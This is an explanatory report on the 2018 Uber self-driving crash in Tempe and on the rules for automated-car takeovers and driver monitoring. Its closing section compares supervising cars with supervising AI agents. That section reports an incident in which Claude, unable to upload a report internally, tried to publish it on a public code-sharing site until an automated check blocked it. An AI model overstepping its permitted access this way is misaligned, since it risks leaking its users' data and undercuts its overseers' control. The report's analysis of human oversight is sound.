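The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez spent 34 per cent of that moving time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. At the speed limit of 45 mph, a car travels more than 500 metres in that time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. Tempe police analysed almost 22 minutes of the trip and found a similar share, 31 per cent, according to Phoenix New Times.

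Streaming records show that Vasquez's account played the television show *The Voice* from 9.16 to 9.59 p.m. She and her lawyers have said different things about where her phones were and what she was looking at.

| Account | Personal phone | Work phone | What she was looking at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez to the NTSB | In her purse | On the passenger seat | The car's tablet |
| Her lawyers in court, 2023 | On the passenger seat, playing the show | On her right knee | Work messages |
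| NTSB's finding | At the bottom of the centre console, playing the show | – | Her personal phone |

The tablet's log contradicts the first account. It shows that she did not touch the tablet in the last 19 minutes and that nothing on it needed her input. The second account is harder to rule out. In *Death By Uber 1*, a human factors critique of the official reports, Green says that Vasquez was only listening to the show while she monitored Slack, the messaging program Uber's staff used. The streaming records cannot show whether she was watching, and the phone was outside the camera's view.

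However, before the drive, the camera filmed her taking a phone from her backpack and putting it at the bottom of the console, where she later kept looking. Green says the test protocol required her to monitor the messages. But the NTSB's list of duties for Uber's safety drivers does not include reading messages, and company policy banned phone use at the wheel. Drivers were to pull over or finish the route before reporting a disengagement to their supervisor. The NTSB's account is therefore more likely, but Vasquez later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, so no trial tested either version.

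### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

Investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was considerably better than in the footage from the car's forward cameras, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. If a driver could have seen only what the footage shows, even an attentive one would have had only about 0.8 seconds to begin braking. Phoenix New Times reports that experts at Wolf Technical Services could not explain why the video was so underexposed.

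Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague holding a bicycle and could see her from 194 metres away. The officer knew what to look for and was driving at 5 mph, so an unprepared driver at 44 mph would have seen Herzberg from a shorter distance. Still, 194 metres is almost twice the distance at which the car's radar detected Herzberg, and nothing blocked the view.

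Drivers in a bend mostly look along their own lane, so even an attentive one might not have noticed Herzberg at 5.6 seconds. The NTSB therefore also calculated from 3.9 seconds, when the car reached the straight, 243 feet (74.1 metres) from the point of impact. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or 9.02 metres per second squared. At 44 mph it covers 19.67 metres per second, so

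stopping distance = 19.67² / (2 × 9.02) = 21.4 metres (70 feet)

time to react = (74.1 − 21.4) / 19.67 = 2.7 seconds.

The NTSB gives a more cautious 1.9 seconds. It seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time left before impact. But a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so a driver who braked after 1.9 seconds would have stopped about 15 metres before the point of impact. The NTSB gives 3.5 seconds when counting from the first radar detection, and an overall range of 2 to 4 seconds.

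Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Claims Journal (2018). ABC10 reports their view that an attentive driver could have stopped 42 feet (13 metres) short. According to Phoenix New Times, police also calculated that braking would have delayed the car by 0.57 seconds, long enough for Herzberg to walk another 2.64 feet. She needed 2.1 feet to get clear, so the car would have missed her by only about 16 centimetres.

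Most drivers who are watching the road should be able to start braking within two to three seconds, since even the distracted drivers in the BMW simulator took only about that long. Even a driver who braked late, 3 seconds after reaching the straight, would have slowed to about 40 km/h by the point of impact.

But a supervising driver must also decide that the car is not going to brake by itself, and over a quarter of Volvo's track drivers did so too late or not at all. Uber may have encouraged similar delays by expecting drivers to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. This is convincing for a driver ready to brake on seeing a pedestrian, but less so for one who first waits to see whether the car will respond.

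### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that this was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

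Volvo simulated the crash with its collision warning and automatic braking systems on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle across 20 variants. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. With no action by the driver, the car slowed enough in 17 variants for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian function was also specified for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that at the point where braking would have begun. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

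The warning alone might have helped, because a safety driver with the average response time of 0.8 seconds could have stopped after a warning 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver who took 3 seconds to respond, as Vasquez had earlier that night, could not have. Uber disabled Volvo's systems, which left the safety driver as the only protection against a failure of Uber's own software. The NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads.

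### One driver and few checks

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle. The driver watched the road while the other person recorded events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which let the company run more cars. Vasquez had started training as the second person and switched to working alone in October 2017.

The NTSB found that going from two people in the car to one removed someone who could help watch the road and remind the driver to pay attention. It also gave the driver a task that required looking away from the road. According to Green, some employees had worried that lone drivers would get bored and distracted. At least one supervisor asked for the second person back because cars with one occupant often returned damaged.

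Uber had a camera pointed at every safety driver but rarely reviewed the recordings. It told investigators that it usually checked them only after someone reported a possible violation, and it could not document how often it checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it still identified 18 safety drivers who had broken its phone policy, and it retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It probably missed others because it checked so rarely.

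The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. A few minutes of that night's footage would have shown the problem. Her record was clean, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. An "It Can Wait" poster in Uber's garage showed a driver looking at a phone, according to WIRED's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022).

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. It gave the duties of a safety manager to its head of operations, who had no background in the field. The division trained its drivers on a closed course to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. But the software it was testing was not designed to expect them.

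Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, also warned senior managers about the cars in an email days before the crash, according to Fortune (2018). He wrote that in February a car had been "damaged nearly every other day". Uber's records show only 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle. Miller may have also counted minor damage and incidents during manual driving. Uber's records give little indication of how well the drivers were watching the road.

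### The NTSB's findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor either the road or the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture.

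The NTSB also named Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. The state did not require companies to apply before they tested cars with a driver inside, and its oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum. The last contributing factor was Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. Signs on the central reservation prohibited crossing there, but the reservation also had a brick feature that looked like a path, which the city later replaced with rocks. The NTSB sent safety recommendations to Uber, Arizona, NHTSA and the association of state motor vehicle administrators.

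Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with many changes.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on the driver | Recordings, rarely reviewed | Camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor |
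| Volvo's warning and braking | Off in automated mode | On |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | One-second pause; hard braking only if it could prevent a crash | No pause; hard braking also to make a crash less severe |
| Predicting a person's path | Earlier positions discarded when the classification changes | Earlier positions kept; crossing away from a crosswalk expected |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
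| Top speed in testing | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber ran the crash data through its software from September 2018. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before. This is evidence that the company had fixed these faults, but much weaker evidence about how the software would handle other hazards, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this crash.

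Uber also said that removing the pause had not caused more unnecessary hard braking. It tested this at up to 25 mph, so the result does not show whether the pause had been needed at 45 mph. Lowering the speed was itself a large improvement because it cut the stopping distance from about 21 metres to 7.

Uber resolved the conflict between its own system and Volvo's emergency braking with a fairly simple change. It moved its radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. Uber had both systems running together nine months after the crash.

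### The prosecution of Vasquez

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is located, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. They passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, according to Jones Day (2019). Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part in a letter of 4 March 2019, but gave no reasons. Polk returned the case for a decision on other charges and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen, because the video was probably inaccurate. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

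Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. She was the only person convicted over Herzberg's death.

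### Two views of responsibility

The prosecution argued that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash* quotes the prosecutor as saying that the company relied on her to be its eyes and ears. She had three weeks of training and knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel. The streaming began at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so attention fading during a long watch cannot explain why she started the show. If she was watching it, she chose to do so before the automation had done anything that night.

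Her lawyers argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. One of them told the court that, with a single driver, a fatal crash was bound to happen eventually. In an earlier motion, according to Phoenix New Times, the defence claimed that Uber had knowingly put the public and its own drivers at risk to stay competitive, with help from Arizona's governor and the Tempe police.

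Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB contradicts itself, because it found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures yet named a person's failure to monitor as the probable cause. Green also objects in *Death By Uber 3* that the police judged Vasquez by data on people driving ordinary cars, who have not spent months watching a system that almost always works. Vasquez had completed this route in automated mode 73 times. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, thought this explained why she felt able to look at her phone. He thought Uber had become complacent too when it removed the second person because testing was going well.

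Green's first objection is only partly right. The NTSB does not assign fault, so "probable cause" does not mean that Vasquez was the most to blame, and a lapse can be both common and someone's own choice. But journalists and courts easily mistake a probable cause for a finding of fault. Some scholars call someone in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly control.

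Part of the disagreement is about the car's level of automation. Green and *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, both treat it as Level 3. On that view, Vasquez was entitled to a takeover request, and a request 0.2 seconds before impact would be useless. But the NTSB describes the system as intended for Level 4 and still under development, and Uber required its safety driver to watch the road at all times. That requirement strengthens the case against her, but it also means Uber's safety plan depended on continuous human attention, which research had long shown to be unreliable.

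Uber was also in a better position than any individual driver to foresee a lapse. Suppose that each of the 254 safety drivers at its Tempe centre had only a 1 per cent chance of being dangerously distracted at some point in a given month. The chance that at least one of them would be is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁴ = 92 per cent.

It was reasonable to expect a driver to put the phone away, but not to expect that all 254 drivers always would, since Uber already knew of 18 who had not. Vasquez could have prevented this crash by watching the road. Uber could have made it much less likely with a second person in the car, an alert when the driver looked away, or Volvo's own automatic braking. It adopted all three within nine months.

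## Rules and safeguards for a slow or absent driver

Uber's test car had almost no protection if its one safety driver stopped watching. Carmakers that want to sell a Level 3 car in Europe, Japan and many other countries must build in that protection. The main requirements come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that drive themselves within a lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version capped speed at 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself on the way to a safe stop.

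### From the request to a standstill

The reason for a takeover request determines when the car must issue it. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For roadworks, a fallen load or a system fault, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. Regulation 157 also prescribes the sequence of steps that follows the request.

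| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off entertainment on its built-in screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent and adds vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, starts a minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
| After that | Brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², in the safest place it can reach |

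At 120 km/h the car travels 333 metres in the first 10 seconds after the request, then another 139 metres during the 8.3 seconds it takes to brake. For a planned exit, it must therefore issue the request at least 472 metres ahead. The driver can still take over during braking, so he has about 18 seconds in all.

The car must also avoid collisions during this time. If avoiding one requires braking at 5 metres per second squared or harder, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary, and may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. In the BMW simulator experiment, drivers had to avoid a wreck 5 or 7 seconds ahead. A car that complied with Regulation 157 would have to stop behind the wreck by itself. Braking from 120 km/h at 5 metres per second squared, it would need 111 metres, and even the drivers given 5 seconds had 167 metres.

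The regulation has two important gaps. After a severe fault, such as the loss of an electronic control unit, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre at once and may no longer be able to meet the other requirements. The regulation also offers no protection in a silent failure, when the car would neither issue a takeover request nor brake in an emergency.

### Ten seconds and the slowest drivers

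Ten seconds is longer than nearly all measured takeover times. In Pipkorn's experiment on public roads, every driver switched off the automation within that time, and 90 per cent of the heavily distracted drivers tested by Kuehn and colleagues did so within 7 to 8 seconds. The log-normal distribution fitted earlier to the BMW drivers' steering times gives

share above 10 s = P(Z > (ln 10 − 1.232) / 0.353) = P(Z > 3.03) ≈ 0.1 per cent,

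compared with 2 per cent above 7 seconds. An estimate so far into the tail, from 13 people who were awake, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But the exact share matters less than it would without the minimal risk manoeuvre, because a driver who takes 12 seconds finds the car braking with its hazard lights on, instead of hitting something.

Regulation 157 does less about drivers who take over too soon. In Kuehn and colleagues' study, many drivers switched off the automation well before they first looked in a mirror. Under the regulation, a driver who responds to the request by taking hold of the wheel gets control only if he passes the car's attentiveness check, but he can pass by looking at the road ahead, without looking in a mirror. If he also brakes, he can end the automation without passing the check.

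A common mistake in the Autopilot crash files was cancelling the automatic steering without realising it, which left the cruise control on. A rule in Regulation 157 should prevent this. When a driver switches off a system covered by the regulation, the car may not automatically switch to another function that keeps steering or controlling its speed. The driver is then fully in charge, and the car must notify them of this.

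Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops in a slow traffic jam is at little risk, but on an open motorway other drivers may hit it from behind, as happened to the two Teslas that stopped in live lanes in October 2025. This is presumably why the regulation requires automatic lane changes above 60 km/h, though a car that can't find a gap may still have to stop in its lane.

### Time budgets fitted to the driver

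Ten seconds is also an arbitrary figure for any particular driver. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, worked out how large a buffer the car should add to a driver's predicted takeover time. Their simulator experiment had the same design as the earlier study of how drivers rated their own takeovers. The 57 participants had 7 seconds to avoid a crash ahead, and none of them crashed.

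Drivers did best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after their first deliberate input. They braked and steered more gently, stayed further from a collision and felt safer. Every driver had 7 seconds in total, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means that the driver responded within 1 to 2 seconds. The researchers did not assign the buffers, so quick responders may be better drivers or may have had an easier situation. Giving a slow driver the same buffer might not make him drive as well as they did.

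Most drivers said they would have liked more than 7 seconds, and those who had responded slowly wanted the most. From their answers, Liang and colleagues derived a rule:

time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 s, if the prediction is 3 s or less

time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 s, if it is longer.

If the car predicts that a driver will take 2 seconds, the driver would get 8.35 seconds, and a prediction of 5 seconds would give 10.3. Because of the step in the rule, a slightly slower driver can get less time. A prediction of 3 seconds gives 9.35 seconds, but a prediction of 3.1 gives only 8.4. A smooth formula would avoid this drop.

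The rule's average error against the drivers' preferred time budgets was 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. This is a weak test, because the two buffers came from the same drivers' preferences. Liang and colleagues also did not compare the rule with a longer fixed time budget, such as 9 seconds, which might have done about as well. No driver in the experiment experienced an adaptive time budget.

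The prediction of the driver's takeover time is likely to be the weak point in a real car. Liang and colleagues would take it from existing models, which use measures such as a driver's characteristics and spare mental capacity. If the model predicts 2.5 seconds and the driver takes 7, the time budget of 8.85 seconds leaves less than 2 for the manoeuvre. The model may well fail to predict the slowness of the drivers who most need extra time. Adaptive time budgets therefore seem more useful for making routine takeovers comfortable than for protecting the slowest drivers. Liang and colleagues intend them mainly for situations that are not time-critical.

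### Watching the driver

A car can adjust to an inattentive driver only if it can detect one. Older systems measure force on the steering wheel, which shows that something is pulling on the wheel but not that anyone is looking at the road. Newer ones use an infrared camera aimed at the driver's face to estimate which way the head and eyes are turned and whether the eyelids are closing.

The camera must check different things depending on the driver's role. A Level 3 driver may look away, so Regulation 157 requires the car to check only whether he is available. The car must start a takeover request if he leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles his belt. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns him for up to 15 seconds before issuing a takeover request.

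If a driver falls asleep at 120 km/h and the manufacturer uses the full time these limits allow, the car could take 30 seconds to detect this and 15 to warn him, then wait 10 seconds after the takeover request before braking for 8.3 seconds. The car would travel almost 2 km in about a minute with him asleep before it stopped. This is acceptable only if the automation can drive without him throughout that minute.

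Level 2 drivers have to pay attention all the time, which is harder to check. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires their cars to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, the eyes are on the road, or both. The car must warn a driver who seems disengaged and stop if the driver keeps ignoring the warnings. The regulation acknowledges that drivers supervise less as a system gets better, and that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road.

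Escalating alerts make people respond, but in the month-long trial by Mueller and colleagues, drivers responded promptly without paying steady attention. The track test by Llaneras and colleagues was more encouraging, perhaps because drivers who ignored reminders had to take hold of the wheel.

Gaze tracking also misses drivers who look but do not act. Almost all the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track would have appeared attentive to a camera.

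Driver monitoring is still worth having because it can catch long lapses like the ones before the Tempe crash, but many cars do it badly. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems: 11 were poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

### Removing the human fallback

Google concluded early on that the person was the wrong fallback. By its own later account, in 2012 it lent automated cars to employees from outside the project for motorway driving. They had promised in writing to pay attention at all times and knew they were on camera. One turned round at 65 mph (105 km/h) to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, who later ran the project under its new name, Waymo, said the recordings also showed people napping and putting on make-up. Google gave up on sharing the driving with a person and worked towards Level 4.

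Google published no figures from this trial, so outsiders cannot tell how typical the lapses were. The employees had to supervise the car, as at Level 2, so their behaviour is good evidence against relying on constant supervision but little evidence of how people behave when they may look away until they get a takeover request.

A car without a driver must handle every situation itself or stop safely, and nobody inside can correct its mistakes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recently recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Driverless cars have also got in the way of emergency crews, who had no driver to ask to move the car. An attentive person at the wheel could have prevented many of these incidents.

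### The short career of Level 3 cars

The argument for Level 3 is that it requires less of people than Level 2 does. On Volvo's track, drivers who got a takeover request did much better than those who were supervising. Regulation 157 also requires the car to handle most sudden hazards itself and to stop if the driver does nothing. Three manufacturers have put such cars on the road.

| System | On the road from | Top speed | What happened to it |
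|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | 2021, Japan | 50 km/h | Honda leased out 100 cars and soon ended production of the model |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | 2022, Germany; later two US states | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h in Germany | Left out of the revised S-Class in early 2026 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 2024, Germany | 60 km/h | Reportedly left out of the revised 7 Series in 2026 |

Liang and colleagues note that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds to respond. This is the minimum in Regulation 157. There seem to be no public reports of a fatal crash with one of these three systems in control. That is weak evidence of safety, because few people bought the systems and they worked mostly in slow traffic, where a car can stop within a few metres.

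Manufacturers said they withdrew Level 3 systems because of cost, weak demand and narrow operating conditions. A Level 2 system that works on nearly every road is cheaper to build and easier to sell. Buyers therefore end up supervising a car that rarely needs intervention, which research suggests is the role people perform worst. Level 3 may return, since General Motors has announced an "eyes-off" car for 2028 and Mercedes-Benz has said it is working on a version that works at higher speeds.

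### Europe's dispute over Tesla

The most contested Level 2 approval is for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the company has renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for the Netherlands in April 2026. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it immediately. Sensors check their eyes and whether their hands are free, and drivers who are persistently inattentive temporarily lose access to the system.

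RDW used an exemption for technology that does not fit existing EU rules. The UN's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, had adopted draft amendments to Regulation 171 that give these systems more freedom, although Norway's delegate warned that they might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the amendments let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without asking the driver. Under them, drivers can take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere. Tesla's system combines hands-off driving with such manoeuvres in towns and on rural roads too.

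The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, opposes the approval. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that drivers supervise worse as the car appears more capable, and that monitoring can reduce this problem but not remove it. It also points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes with these systems. Britain and Japan had asked for a pause in the UN's work on driver assistance until there was more experience with what the rules already allow.

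RDW replied that it had run more than 1,000 tests over 18 months and used data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that by June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with it in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is reassuring about frequent, obvious failures, but it can't show much about rare ones. At 5 deaths per billion km, roughly the rate in Europe's safer countries, one would expect only 0.12 deaths in 24 million km even if the system made no difference.

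The distance also averages only 600 km per car. Most of these drivers were new to the system, and several studies of owners found that inattention grew over the first month. RDW seems to have become more cautious. It first described the system as safer than other driver assistance, but by June it said "at least as safe". It now requires monthly rather than yearly reports from Tesla, which should help show whether drivers become less attentive. But outsiders can't check the original safety review because, Popa reports, RDW has kept it confidential at Tesla's request.

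EU countries are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the national approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have granted. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026). France, long one of the main sceptics, followed on 4 December (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). The European Commission still wants further safety changes before an EU-wide approval (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

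Tesla had by then tightened its driver monitoring and lowered the car's maximum speed from 50 per cent above the speed limit to 10 per cent above it. In a 50 km/h zone, that reduces the top speed from 75 km/h to 55 and the stopping distance under hard braking from 27 metres to 15. The lower speed is more certain to help than the tighter monitoring, because it works even when the driver is not paying attention.

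### Liability and new rules for automated cars

The UN regulations leave national law to decide who is responsible during a takeover request. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised car, called the user-in-charge, is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. A takeover request starts a transition period, and this protection ends when the driver takes control or the period runs out. The Act requires the period to be long enough for the driver to prepare, and the car to deal safely with a driver who does not respond. Still, a driver who takes 12 seconds to take control when the period is 10 could be legally responsible before they are controlling the car. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

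China has allowed Level 3 only on a small scale. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two models, one from Changan for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h and one from Arcfox for up to 80 km/h, both on designated roads. It has been stricter about Level 2 since the fatal Xiaomi crash in Anhui. The ministry told manufacturers not to advertise driver assistance as autonomous driving, and it drafted a compulsory standard that would require monitoring drivers' hands and eyes. Tesla nevertheless began rolling out its assisted driving software to some cars in China in December 2026, according to Claims Journal.

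The UN adopted a much broader regulation in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185, covering automated driving systems in cars, buses, vans, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles. Regulation 157 covers a single function on motorway-like roads. Countries that adopt the new regulation will also have a common way to approve cars that drive themselves elsewhere, including cars without a human fallback.

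In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without advance approval, and NHTSA acts if it finds a defect. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency was developing requirements and tests for how automated vehicles behave on the road, and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA had also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. Nobody on board such a vehicle can take over, so the behaviour tests would have to provide the assurance that a driver was supposed to provide.

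### The NTSB's recommendations after Tempe

These American plans concern how the vehicle drives, but after the Tempe crash the NTSB was mainly concerned with how companies supervise the people who test it. In letters of December 2019, it asked NHTSA to require every company that tests automated cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and to judge whether the company's safeguards, including its monitoring of safety drivers, were good enough (NTSB, 2019). It asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same.

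NHTSA has not adopted the central recommendation, and safety self-assessments are still voluntary. Since 2021 the agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. This has made much more information public, but crash reports can't reveal before a crash that a company is not checking on its drivers. A 2021 Arizona law requires paperwork from companies that want to run cars with nobody at the wheel, but it doesn't require an application for testing with a safety driver. Uber, which also received a recommendation, sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, about a year after the letters.

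So a company could apparently still test in Arizona as Uber did in 2018, with one person in the car and no outside review of how the company keeps that person attentive. The industry's guidance advises against this, but it is voluntary.

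## What the driving evidence implies for other fast automated systems

Uber relied on one person to catch the mistakes of a self-driving system that seldom made serious ones. Many people now have a similar job supervising AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks such as writing and running code or sending email. An agent can finish an action before its user has read what it is about to do. Several researchers have compared agents with self-driving cars, but few have tested whether people supervise the two in the same way.

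### Driving levels for software

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt SAE's driving levels to agents of every kind, from no autonomy (A.0) to full autonomy (A.5). At A.2 the agent does a range of tasks, and the person in charge, like a Level 2 driver, has to stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time.

Level numbers are a poor guide to what the user must do, because each scheme defines them differently. In *Data Agents* (2026), a survey of programs that prepare and analyse data, a Level 3 agent works under human supervision, whereas the driver of a Level 3 car may stop supervising. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a Level 3 agent decides when to hand control back, which is closer to SAE's meaning. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids the problem by defining each level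 by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts these roles.

Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, draws a stronger conclusion from driving. Tan considers Level 2 the worst arrangement and thinks some computer systems already work this way. A machine-learning program that schedules computing jobs may handle ordinary cases so well that its operators stop watching, and then get worse without triggering an alert. Tan would rather have a simpler, verified program take over automatically than hand control to a person under time pressure, much as Bainbridge recommended for failures that unfold within seconds. But Tan takes the claim about human attention from the car industry and offers no data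 on people who run computer systems.

### Noticing and understanding an agent's error

To prevent harm as the fallback, a person must notice the problem, understand it, and have enough time to respond, a working control and a safe state to bring the system to. If each of these five conditions held in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

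A harmful command can be harder to recognize than a pedestrian in the road, because it can look much like a harmless one. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude and Claude Code, a coding agent based on it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. A person skimming the commands would have seen one upload follow another, and to catch the problem would have had to notice that the second destination was public.

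Software also has an advantage over driving because other programs can check an agent's work. Tan points out that much of this work can be tested reliably and with little effort. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that checking may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance.

Even someone who notices a problem may misunderstand it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The crew had more than four minutes between the sensor failure and the crash, which killed all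 228 people on board. Drivers in takeover experiments typically have only a few seconds, but the crash shows that more time alone does not guarantee a good response.

People also misjudge automated advice when they are in no hurry. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021; not the Green who criticized the Tempe investigation) reviewed research on officials who use algorithms. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of this research concerns predictions about people, which are hard to check, so an engineer may do better at judging a command that deletes a database.

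### Half a second against two

Suppose an agent sends a payment that nobody can recall, and the action takes 0.5 seconds. The person watching needs 2 seconds to respond, about as long as the drivers in the BMW simulator took to brake when they had 5 seconds. Even if the person notices the error instantly and the stop takes effect at once, the timing condition fails:

0 + 2 + 0 > 0.5.

The stop comes 1.5 seconds too late, and it would still be too late with the 0.8-second average response time of Google's safety drivers. If the agent sends a payment every half second, the person can limit the damage, but four payments go out before the stop. With 100 such agents, 400 would go out.

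Software can delay an action, unlike a car approaching a wreck. If a payment system holds each payment for 10 seconds, a person who needs 2 seconds to respond has 8 seconds to notice an error. If the system instead holds each payment until a person approves it, that person has no deadline.

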